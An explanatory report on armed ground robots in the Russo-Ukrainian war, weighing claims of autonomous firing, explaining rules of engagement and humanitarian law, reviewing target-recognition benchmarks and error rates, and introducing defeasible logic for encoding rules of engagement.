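# Robot tanks that decide to fire by logical rules of engagement

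## Armed ground robots and their rules of engagement

A robot tank is an armed ground vehicle with no crew on board. It can be any size, and it may be driven remotely or act on its own. Few of those now at war look much like tanks. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) traces the armed, remote-controlled vehicle back to the French army of the First World War, and compares most ground robots in the Russo-Ukrainian war to flatbed trolleys on tracks. The armed ones usually carry a machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher on a motorised turret. *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) describes a heavier machine, the Vatag, which its developers built to take a 25 mm cannon like the one on the American Bradley fighting vehicle.

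By nearly every account, a person still decides when armed ground robots fire. A robot tank that decided for itself would have to recognise what was in front of it, check that against its rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force), and then fire or hold fire. Researchers have proposed writing these orders as logical rules that a computer could apply. Judging that proposal requires knowing what current machines do and what the orders contain.

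### Who selects the target and who fires

Armies can divide the work between operator and machine in three ways. Under remote control, a person watches the video, picks the target, aims and fires, while the vehicle carries the camera and the gun. Under human approval, software searches the scene, marks a target and may aim at it, but the gun doesn't fire until a person approves. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.

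That last wording follows the US Department of Defense's definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as the model of the standard view. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a stop button can still count as autonomous. The practical test is whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing. A weapon that is remotely controlled or needs human approval will not, but an autonomous one will.

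Lundgren and Wood object that the definition is broad enough to include missile-interception systems and even landmines, which armies have had for decades. The breadth does little harm here, because it keeps attention on who selects targets and who fires rather than on how sophisticated the software is.

Human approval can involve little checking, as when an operator sees a box drawn around a blurred shape and has two seconds to press a key. A vehicle's control arrangement can also change without any visible sign. Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that military institutions wrote their procurement rules for hardware and never planned for a weapon that gains abilities through a software update a week after purchase.

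### Ground robots in Ukraine in 2026

Ukraine's forces logged 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 11,028 in April and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. October brought a record 31,398, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The units record these missions themselves and earn points for each successful one, which they can spend on equipment, so they benefit from reporting more missions. Purchases have also risen, though. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles contracted since January at more than 22,000, nearly twice the total for 2025.

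Farrell describes the vast majority of these missions as simple supply runs. Robots do this work because small Russian attack drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks. The published totals don't show what share of missions involve combat, because they are labelled differently and may or may not include it. The Ministry of Defence called its total of more than 100,000 "logistics and evacuation missions", while dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026) called the March figure "combat and logistical".

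UNITED24 Media, a government-linked outlet, puts assault missions by robots with gun turrets in the "dozens". In Tucha (2026), *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, NC13, a strike unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, claims more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months, along with 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. Some of NC13's vehicles carry explosives and blow up with their target, so this tally does not count only robots with guns. The total of more than 163 operations is very small compared with the more than 111,000 missions that all units logged from January to August, but it covers one unit over a slightly different period and cannot be used as a national figure.

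The armed share of the fleet may grow. Maksym Vasylchenko, director of the Ukrainian maker Tencore, told BBC News (in a report republished by MyJoyOnline) that he expected demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026, at least 10 to 15 per cent of them armed. Tencore sells these robots, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

The best-documented fight took place in the summer of 2025, when a single robot, the Droid TW 12.7 from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, defended an intersection for 45 days with a heavy machine gun. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) describes how it worked, based on an interview with the Third Army Corps. Aerial drones watched the approaches and reported any movement. Once the threat was confirmed, the operator, about 10 kilometres away, received a signal and fired the machine gun. The robot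 left its position briefly every two days for maintenance and ammunition, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*.

Armed ground robots also attack. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war, according to Washington Examiner's *Ukraine’s all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first* (2026). North of Dobropillya, Noone writes, operators killed a five-man Russian squad with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns. In November, Russian sources claimed that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots against positions near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. That attack seems to have failed. Axe (2026),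 in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated it. Assaults without infantry still need human operators. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, makes this point about an earlier attack at Lyptsi in December 2024, which used dozens of ground robots and drones and needed people to run all the ground vehicles.

Some turrets already do part of the gunner's work. The commander of NC13, callsign Makar, described the routine to Ukrainska Pravda. The operator sets a sector, and the turret sweeps it. When the software detects movement or a heat signature, it starts tracking and alerts the operator, who controls the firing. One person can watch three or four sectors this way. This is close to human approval, since the machine finds the target and the person decides whether to fire.

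Ukrainian officers give two reasons for leaving the decision to fire to the operator. Ukrainska Pravda mentions the risk of friendly fire. An officer of the 33rd Mechanised Brigade, callsign Afghan, told BBC News that a robot could pick out the wrong person or attack a civilian. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska adds in Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live in the areas where these forces fight.

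Outside observers agree with the officers, who might be expected to say this even if it were untrue, since Ukraine's official position depends on it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary on the April operation, describes ground robots as mostly remotely operated, with autonomy limited to particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* goes further, citing a report from the think tank CSIS that concludes humans still make all attack decisions.

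### Claims of autonomy

When makers and reporters call a robot tank "autonomous", they may mean that it can drive, find a target or shoot on its own, or that it can run for a long time without a recharge. Much of the apparent disagreement about robot tanks disappears once it is clear which ability each claim is about.

The most striking claims of 2026 are about driving. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* reports that Ukraine's Lava regiment sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route, and that it steered itself for 93 per cent of the way. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional map, and a person took over for one 1.4-kilometre stretch. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes the same run as nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention".

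Tencore claimed a world first of its own for a 17-hour route in late August. The company explained in UNIAN's *В Україні вперше у світі НРК виконав місію під керуванням штучного інтелекту* that its navigation kit detects roads and old wheel tracks, determines whether a fallen tree or wrecked vehicle blocks the way, and keeps the robot moving when the link to the operator drops. But in an interview published in November, the company called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first and named no unit, as Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. Both claims are about steering and give no information about who would fire a gun.

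Claims that a robot fired autonomously tend to look weaker when compared with accounts of the fighting. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the AI system itself as engaging Russian troops during the 45-day defence. The Third Army Corps, which ran the operation, attributes the shooting to the operator. According to UNITED24 Media, a smaller DevDroid robot, the TW-7.62, has artificial intelligence for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". But razomua.media's *Droid TW‑7.62 by DevDroid repelled an assault* cites DevDroid as reporting that an operator ran one of these robots remotely when it repelled an assault. Both statements could be true if the software can do more than its users allow, or if "engagement" means only keeping the gun on a target, but neither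 account shows which explanation is right.

News Anyway describes the Buria, a grenade-launcher turret from Frontline Robotics, as driven "autonomously" towards Russian positions. But the company's business development chief, quoted a few lines later, says two operators drive it from 20 to 50 kilometres away.

Makar told Ukrainska Pravda that a user can mark the edges of a wood for a grenade-launcher turret, and that if infantry is moving there the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone". Read literally, this describes an autonomous weapon system. But in the same passage he describes a soldier controlling the turret remotely from cover and entering coordinates, which suggests that the person chooses the area and the moment to fire, and the turret only spreads the grenades across that area. This is one commander's description of a product, and he cites no case in which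 the turret engaged targets independently.

None of this reporting contains a confirmed case of a ground robot that selected a target and fired on it by itself. The closest reported case involves aerial drones. Small Wars Journal reports a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones, in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially says it fields no such systems. Ukraine also uses automated turrets against attack drones. In Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*, the Ukrainian air force spokesman credits them with shooting down jet-powered drones but does not specify whether a person approves each shot. Deciding whether to fire at an aircraft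 is also much simpler than deciding whether to fire at people on a road.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Mako observes that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator log or video. Armies also have a lasting reason to want such weapons, because jamming, weather or terrain can break the connection that remote control depends on, and a remotely controlled tank cannot fire without its operator. DevDroid told BBC News that it eventually wants machines that travel to a place, watch for enemy soldiers, engage them if necessary and come back. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects the Ukrainians to work hard on full autonomy and probably achieve it, though Noone adds that even the best machine vision still fails on churned-up ground. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's artificial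 intelligence centre, told the Associated Press that the aim is effectiveness on the battlefield and not 100 per cent autonomy, though that aim still allows for a good deal of autonomy.

### What rules of engagement are

Rules of engagement are written for a particular operation. A commander can issue them for one district and one week, and change them when the situation changes. Some rules come from the law, and others from policy or tactics. For example, a government may want to avoid provoking a neighbouring country, or a battalion may have its own patrols nearby. Soldiers often carry a short version of the rules on a card.

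The orders come in different kinds, and three lines from an imaginary card show the difference:

- Permission: you may fire on military objectives inside the marked zone.
- Prohibition: do not fire on anyone who is surrendering.
- Obligation: if you cannot tell what a vehicle is, hold fire and report it.

A soldier who is permitted to fire can still wait, save ammunition or stay hidden without breaking an order. A prohibition removes that choice. An obligation requires an act, so a soldier who must report after holding fire breaches the rules by forgetting, even if nobody is harmed. People understand these differences easily, but a program that treated "may fire" as "fire" would turn a permission into an obligation and shoot at every target the rules allowed.

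The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of treaty and customary rules on the conduct of armed conflict, and it overrides the card. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but not looser. For example, the card forbids a soldier to attack an enemy tank a kilometre beyond the marked zone, although the law would generally allow it. If the card included an order to fire on a surrendering crew, the order would be unlawful and the soldier would have to refuse it. Following the card does not prove that a shot was lawful, because its author may have left something out.

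Four parts of the law matter most for a robot tank. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The protection of people hors de combat forbids attacks on anyone out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

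An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage at the time. The same building or truck can meet this definition in the morning but not in the afternoon, so a fixed list of target types cannot replace it.

### A road outside a village

In a hypothetical case, a robot tank guards a road outside a village. Its rules of engagement allow it to fire only on military objectives inside a marked zone. Three things arrive.

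The first is a crewed enemy tank that is advancing. It is a military objective under any interpretation, and the permission to fire applies once it enters the zone. The permission alone does not settle whether to fire, because villagers may be nearby and the law requires taking them into account whether or not the card mentions them.

The robot next detects a pickup truck with something long under a cover on its bed. The object may be a mounted machine gun, which would make the truck a military objective, or it may be irrigation pipe. The rules are clear enough in both cases, but the robot cannot determine which case applies, and better drafting would not change that. An order to hold fire and report in cases of doubt at least covers this situation, provided that the robot can detect its own uncertainty.

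The last arrival is another enemy tank of the same type as the first. It stops, and the crew climb out with raised hands, which makes them hors de combat. The tank may still be a military objective, but a shell fired at it would hit the crew beside it. A rule whose only condition was that an enemy tank is inside the zone would give the same result as for the first tank, and the robot would kill people who had surrendered.

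A human operator who controls the tank remotely or approves its fire would probably notice the crew's raised hands, given a clear picture and a few seconds to look. An autonomous robot tank has only its recogniser, the software that turns sensor data into labels such as "tank" or "person". Each label has a confidence score and may be wrong. The crew will survive only if the recogniser detects the surrender and the rules let that detection override a permission to fire that was valid a moment earlier.

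## Recognising vehicles and people

The recogniser has to turn light, heat and radio echoes into short statements that a rule can use, such as "object 7 is a tank, confidence 0.93". This takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a false statement that the rules then use as if it were true.

### From sensor data to a labelled statement

A robot tank might carry three kinds of sensor. An ordinary camera gives the most detail by day. A thermal camera detects the heat objects give off, so it works in the dark and shows a running engine or a human body clearly, but it doesn't show colours or most painted markings. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It measures distance and speed well, even through fog, but reveals little about what an object looks like. Thermal imaging is the most common choice for ground-based tactical vehicles, according to *YOLOatr* (2025),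 a study of target recognition in infrared video.

Detection software then finds the objects in each image and draws a box around each one. Classification gives each box a label from a list and a score between 0 and 1. Most current detectors do both at once, using a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The network can report only what is on the list, so if the list contains only "tank", "truck" and "person", it will either label a combine harvester as one of those or not report it.

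Tracking links the boxes from one video frame to the next, so that the software treats them as a single moving object. A track supplies speed and direction, which a still picture lacks, and it allows the recogniser to average its scores over many frames. Averaging reduces random flicker but doesn't correct a steady error, such as when a tarpaulin makes a load of pipe look like a machine gun in every frame. Tracking can also mix up two vehicles. If a tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out at the other end, the software may attach the tank's history to the tractor.

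The last step compares the label's score with a confidence threshold, which the score must reach before the system treats the label as a fact. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a proposed component that checks each lethal action against encoded rules, also depends on certainty scores and thresholds. Once a label has passed, the system treats a score of 0.91 the same as one of 0.99. If a label falls below the threshold, the rules receive no statement about the object, and the system must not treat this as a finding that the object isn't a tank.

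A label scored at 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the recogniser is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the labels it scores at 0.9 are true. Designers can measure calibration on test pictures, but the result holds only where conditions resemble those in the pictures.

### Combining evidence from several sensors

When sensors disagree, the system needs a method for settling on one answer. In *Paraconsistent Intuitionistic Fuzzy Relational Data Model*, Sunderraman and Wang work through a case in which an autonomous vehicle has to tell T-60, T-72 and T-80 tanks apart. The scenario comes from a 1994 article by the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian and is now of historical interest. It is an exercise in database theory with assumed numbers, and nobody built the vehicle. The T-60 was a Soviet light tank of the Second World War, so no army would expect to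 meet one alongside a T-80.

Every statement in the example has two numbers between 0 and 1, one for belief and one for doubt. If they add up to less than 1, information is missing, and if they add up to more than 1, the evidence conflicts. An ordinary confidence score cannot distinguish these cases, because 0.5 could mean no evidence or strong evidence on both sides.

The robot tank has a radar and separate sensors for an observed vehicle's gun characteristics and speed. Rules connect each reading to a type of tank. For instance, a gun with characteristic c3 indicates a T-72 with belief 0.85 and doubt 0.10, while high speed is evidence against a T-72. The observations also have belief and doubt values, because a sensor can misread.

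To judge whether the first object is a T-72, the method combines each sensor's observation with the matching rule. It keeps the lower belief and the higher doubt, on the principle that a conclusion is no more reliable than its weakest support. In the table, the first number of each pair is belief and the second is doubt.

| Sensor and reading | Observation | Rule for a T-72 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
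| Radar, r3 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Gun, c3 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| Speed, high | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.85 |

The gun is evidence that the object is a T-72, but the radar and the speed are evidence against it. Merging the three results in the same way gives the lowest belief, 0.05, and the highest doubt, 0.95, so the object is almost certainly not a T-72.

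Sunderraman and Wang instead give a belief of 0.05 and a doubt of 0, and conclude that the vehicle could not identify any of its three objects. The difference comes from an intermediate step called projection, which drops the sensor reading from the record and keeps only the object and the type. Projection takes the highest belief and the lowest doubt over every possible reading, including readings that the sensor never made. An unrecorded reading has a belief of 0 and a doubt of 0, so the lowest doubt is 0 and the radar's doubt of 0.95 is lost. Wang, Smarandache and colleagues reprint the example with the same result in *Interval Neutrosophic Sets and Logic*, so a simple misprint is unlikely.

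The two answers would make a robot tank behave differently. A doubt of 0.95 means that the object is something other than a T-72. If doubt is 0 and there is almost no belief either, the robot has almost no information about what the object is, and should report it if ordered to report unknown vehicles.

The hand-calculated answer is also flawed, because its two numbers add up to exactly 1, which indicates complete and consistent evidence, even though the gun sensor disagreed sharply with the other two. Keeping only the weakest support hides the conflict that a pair of numbers is supposed to reveal. It can also discard agreement between sensors. The second object's gun and speed both indicate a T-60 with a belief of 0.80, but the combined belief is 0 because no rule links its radar reading to a T-60.

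Many newer systems learn from examples how to weigh their sensors. Much of the training data comes from civilian driving. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a collection of road images, made partly for the car industry, that supports research on combining visible and thermal images. Learned weighting avoids hand-written belief values, but it cannot make the sensors' errors independent, and agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than it appears when they share a cause of error. If a camera and a thermal camera each mistake 3 per cent of harmless trucks for armed ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same truck only 0.09 per cent of the time. If the same tarpaulin fools both, the figure stays near 3 per cent.

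### Thresholds and rare targets

Raising the confidence threshold makes the system accept fewer labels, so it gives fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. A better recogniser can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with any given recogniser the designer has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how common the target is. Suppose that 1,000 pickup trucks use the road outside the village and 20 of them carry a gun. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of the armed trucks and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others:

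- Of the 20 armed pickups, it flags 19 and misses 1.
- Of the 980 harmless pickups, it flags about 29.
- Of the 48 or so flagged pickups, 19 are armed, which is about 39 per cent.

Even a system that flags 95 per cent of armed pickups and only 3 per cent of harmless ones will produce mostly false alarms if harmless pickups outnumber armed ones by 49 to 1. A robot that fired at every flagged pickup would attack about 29 harmless ones for every 19 armed ones. When a decision depends on several labels, their errors accumulate.

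A higher threshold would make a flagged truck more likely to be armed. If it cut detection to 80 per cent and false alarms to 0.5 per cent, the robot would flag 16 armed trucks and about 5 harmless ones, so about 77 per cent of the flagged trucks would be armed. But it would miss 4 armed trucks instead of 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the guns would be used and who is in the harmless trucks, and the recogniser has no information about either.

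The mix of traffic can change the result just as much. With the original settings and 200 armed trucks in every 1,000, the robot would flag 190 armed trucks and 24 harmless ones, so an alarm would be right 89 per cent of the time. A manufacturer therefore cannot state how often an alarm will be right without knowing where the customer will use the machine. The mix of traffic also affects calibration. A recogniser trained on pictures in which half of all pickups carried guns will tend to give scores that are far too high on a road where one in fifty does.

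### Measured performance in 2025 and 2026

Most published tests of military recognition report average precision. At any confidence threshold, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Average precision combines the two across all thresholds into one number, and 100 per cent would mean that the detector found everything with no false alarms. A box counts as right only if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew around the object. The lenient version requires 50 per cent overlap, while the strict version averages the results at overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent.

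Average precision combines results from all of a detector's thresholds, but a robot on a road would run at only one. An average precision of 30 per cent therefore does not mean that the detector misses 70 per cent of vehicles, and it does not give either of the two rates in the pickup calculation.

In the hardest recent test, a group of European defence companies and research institutes ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military video from France and Norway (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The video includes vehicles such as T-72 tanks and BMP-1 fighting vehicles, and some of it has snow, rain or trees in front of the objects. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

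The best detector scored 29.3 per cent on the lenient measure and 15.9 per cent on the strict one. Large objects were much easier to detect than small ones. The best strict score was 58.9 per cent for large objects and 8.1 per cent for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Large images of people were the easiest task, and the only one on which any detector passed 60 per cent. No detector reached 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air.

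These detectors had learned mainly from everyday civilian pictures, so the test shows how they perform in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers also tried extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities. For the strongest detector, this raised the lenient score on aerial pictures from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent but lowered it on ground-level pictures from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent. The extra training would therefore have made detection worse for a robot tank, which views its surroundings from ground level.

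Some features of the test make the detectors look worse than they are. The hand-drawn boxes around tanks included the gun barrel, so a detector occasionally found the tank but lost points because its own box left the barrel out. The detectors came out between 2020 and 2024, and the researchers excluded the largest versions of one promising model because training them cost too much. They mention newer models that combine vision and language as an option still to explore.

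The task was also easier than a robot tank's because Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, vans and cars into a single class, "vehicle". They did this because their civilian training data had no finer military labels. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the detector could find vehicles, not that it could tell a tank from a bus. They point out that a human operator would still have to judge the threat.

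Training on military vehicles helps a great deal. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on just 24 pictures of each of 15 types of military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 per cent on the strict measure, more than five times the best result in the European benchmark. But the pictures were also much easier, mostly ground-level close-ups collected from the web.

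They then tested the same detector on camouflaged vehicles. In a second round, they used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures and tested again.

| Test pictures | Number of pictures | Ordinary training | With artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
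| Multi-spectral | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The overall drop of about 30 points came mainly from misidentifying the type of vehicle rather than failing to find the vehicles, which generally remained in plain view. The seven types in the camouflage test include the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine fields, so a wrong label could mark a friend as an enemy. Extra training recovered a little under half of the loss. It seems to have made the detector slightly worse at dealing with multi-spectral camouflage, which works against more than one kind of sensor, but the results varied enough between runs that this may be chance. Stein and colleagues tested one detector on a small and uneven set of pictures, so the size of the drop is less certain than the fact that performance fell.

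Unfamiliar conditions are a problem for thermal cameras too. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences between and within collections of infrared drone pictures, caused by weather, time of day, place and type of sensor. Because of these differences, a detector that does well on one collection may do badly on another.

The closest measured case of deliberate disguise comes from the sea. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied systems that have to tell uncrewed attack boats from ordinary traffic. Printed patterns meant to confuse the camera software suppressed detection in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but never made the software classify a hostile boat as harmless. Physical disguise was more serious, because it could get a boat past both the camera check and a radar check that only confirmed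 something was there. The result applies on land too, at least in principle, because a recogniser that judges by appearance alone will accept a good enough imitation, whether a weapon that looks harmless or a decoy that looks like a weapon.

All these figures rest on little data. *YOLOatr* attributes the lack of large labelled collections of infrared images to military confidentiality. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, had to extend an existing set of military drone images because it left out night and thermal conditions. The desert test set in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding* has only 200 images, all from a simulator. Armies and manufacturers may have used footage from the war in Ukraine to train better recognisers than the published ones, but outsiders cannot check how well they work.

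### Appearance and legal status

Even a correct label of "person with rifle" doesn't settle whether the robot may shoot. The person could be an enemy soldier, a police officer or a villager guarding his sheep. The armed villager is generally not a lawful target, but an enemy soldier generally is, even if he has put down his rifle to carry water.

Civilians can also lose and regain their protection from attack without looking any different. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the ban on attacking them lapses while they take a direct part in hostilities. Direct participation means a person's specific involvement in hostile acts, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. A man digging at the roadside may be burying a mine or clearing a ditch, with the same shovel and posture in both cases. If he has already covered the hole when the camera first films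 him, the image will show only a man with a shovel.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), who are sympathetic to the idea of a machine that applies the law, make about the same distinction in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They expect software to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but they list direct participation in hostilities among the things that can still be quite difficult to identify. An aircraft's type is a property of the object, so designers can train a recogniser on examples of it, whereas participation depends on what a person is doing, for whom and why.

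Even for vehicles, identifying the type does not always establish which side the vehicle is on. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a recogniser that solved the puzzle of the three tanks perfectly still could not distinguish a Russian T-72 from a Ukrainian one. The robot would also need other information, such as position reports from friendly units. Captured tanks are harder still, because the tank's type suggests one side but its crew belongs to the other.

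The law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A robot can apply that presumption only if its recogniser indicates when a classification is uncertain, and a recogniser whose only labels are "soldier" and "civilian" may give a high score to the wrong one.

### Surrender and intent

None of these studies tests whether software can recognise that someone is surrendering. Liezenga and colleagues label every human "person", whatever they are doing, and Stein and colleagues trained their detector to recognise only vehicles. Armies may have run such tests without publishing them, but these benchmarks cannot support a claim that a robot tank would spare a surrendering crew.

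Recognising raised arms looks feasible, because existing software can estimate the position of a person's head, arms and legs from video, and the posture is easy to describe. At long range, though, the image may contain too little detail. If a person 1.8 metres tall fills 32 pixels from head to foot, each pixel covers almost 6 centimetres. A raised hand is then two or three pixels across, which is too few to tell whether it is empty or holding a grenade.

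Even a clear picture of someone with raised arms would not establish that they are surrendering, because people also raise their arms to wave, to signal to a driver or to lift something onto a truck. A wounded soldier lying still may look much like a marksman lying in wait, but the law protects only the wounded soldier. Surrender is an intention that a person communicates, and soldiers infer it from the whole situation, such as a stopped tank with open hatches whose crew have walked away from the gun. A recogniser that labels objects one at a time has to pass on each of these details as a separate statement, or it will lose them.

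Attempts to infer hostile intent usually rely on movement. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a reconnaissance vehicle overlooks a town on the edge of a demilitarised zone. Its AI assistant follows a suspicious vehicle, predicts where it will go next, and picks out an area where the suspicious vehicle would be a valid target under the rules of engagement and an attack would not harm civilians or protected buildings. The scenario is intended for discussing ethics and does not include data on how often the prediction would be right.

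Reifschneider measured something close to intent by testing whether a boat's movement showed that it was attacking. He replayed recorded tracks of harmless boats together with attack runs. When attackers posing as pleasure boats headed straight for the defended site at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were approaching it flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 per cent. Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of all harmless traffic and 12.3 per cent of pleasure boats.

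At the higher of those rates, about 120 of the 980 harmless pickups on the road outside the village would cause false alarms. Roads differ from shipping lanes, so the actual number could be different. But pleasure boats had the higher rate because private individuals move less predictably than commercial traffic, and that is probably true on land too. A driver who speeds towards a robot tank may be attacking it, but may also be lost or carrying a wounded child.

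When software cannot be sure that a crew is surrendering, the threshold for accepting a label as fact determines who bears the risk. For the second enemy tank and its crew, the recogniser might produce three labels: "enemy tank, 0.97", "person beside tank, 0.90" and "hands raised, 0.55". With a single threshold of 0.80, the first two become facts and the third is discarded, so the rules receive no evidence of surrender. A designer could instead set a threshold of 0.40 for labels that protect people and keep 0.80 for labels that permit an attack, so that "hands raised" is also accepted as a fact. The robot would then also hold fire more often against crews who were still fighting, and the army could lose the robot or the infantry it was covering.

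## Writing rules of engagement as defeasible logic

Once the recogniser has recorded "hands raised" as a fact, the rules have to let that fact override a permission to fire. Ordinary if-then rules handle this badly because the programmer must write every exception into the original rule. They might begin with "if an enemy tank is inside the zone, the robot may fire". To protect crew who have climbed out to surrender, the condition has to become "if an enemy tank is inside the zone and its crew are not surrendering". It needs another "and not" for wounded crew members, another for villagers beside the road and another for a friendly patrol behind the tank. The programmer has to edit a working rule for each new order from the commander, and after a dozen changes it is hard to be sure what the rule still permits.

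The programmer could keep the old rule and add the rule "if the crew are surrendering, the robot must not fire". But in classical logic, the kind that mathematicians use in proofs, new facts never cancel an earlier conclusion. The robot would conclude both that it may fire and that it must not, and classical logic lets a program derive any statement from a contradiction.

Defeasible logic is one of several systems in which new facts can remove old conclusions. An author can keep the general rule short and write each exception separately. Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, tried this on Covid-19 guidance. One rule required everyone to wear a face mask, and a separate rule with higher priority lifted the duty for people with an exemption. They argue that such rules are easier to understand and that exceptions can be added without altering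 existing rules. They worked through two small cases and did not test whether other readers found the rules clearer. Being able to add exceptions without altering existing rules needs no such test, and it matters for orders that a commander may change every week.

### Facts, rules and priorities

A defeasible theory consists of facts, rules and a priority relation. For a robot tank, the facts would come from the recogniser and from instruments such as the navigation system. *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2023) defines facts as things that are true beyond any doubt. A recogniser's labels are open to doubt, but the logic treats them as facts once they have passed the threshold.

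Each kind of rule has its own arrow:

- The conclusion of a strict rule (→) always follows when its conditions hold. "T-72 → tank" is strict, because every T-72 is a tank.
- The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) follows unless a conflicting applicable rule blocks or overrides it. "Enemy tank ⇒ military objective" is defeasible, because a burnt-out wreck may no longer be worth attacking.
- A defeater (⇝) can stop a conclusion but cannot establish one. "Object in hand ⇝ not surrendering" casts doubt on a surrender without showing that the person is still fighting.

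The priority relation determines which of two conflicting rules prevails, so "r4 > r2" means r4 prevails over r2. The person writing the rules has to specify every priority, because the logic does not automatically favor the more specific, newer or more humane rule.

Rules of engagement also need operators for what the robot must do (O, for obligation) and what it may do (P, for permission). "You may fire" becomes P fire. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so "do not fire" becomes O¬fire, where ¬ means "not". These two rules conflict, but P fire and P¬fire can both hold. Rules without an operator classify things, for example by counting an enemy tank as a military objective.

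### When the system has proved a conclusion

Each step of a derivation records a conclusion and a tag for how firmly the system has reached it. +Δq means that q is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone. +∂q means that q holds defeasibly, after the system has considered everything that counts against it. −Δq and −∂q mean that the system has shown the corresponding proof of q to be impossible.

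A rule is applicable when the system has proved all its conditions. On the definition that Dennis and Perea del Olmo use, the system reaches +∂q immediately if it already has +Δq. Otherwise, it has to meet three requirements:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q is applicable.
2. The opposite of q, written ∼q, has no definite proof.
3. Every rule for ∼q, including any defeater, either has a condition that the system has shown it cannot prove, or loses to an applicable rule for q with higher priority.

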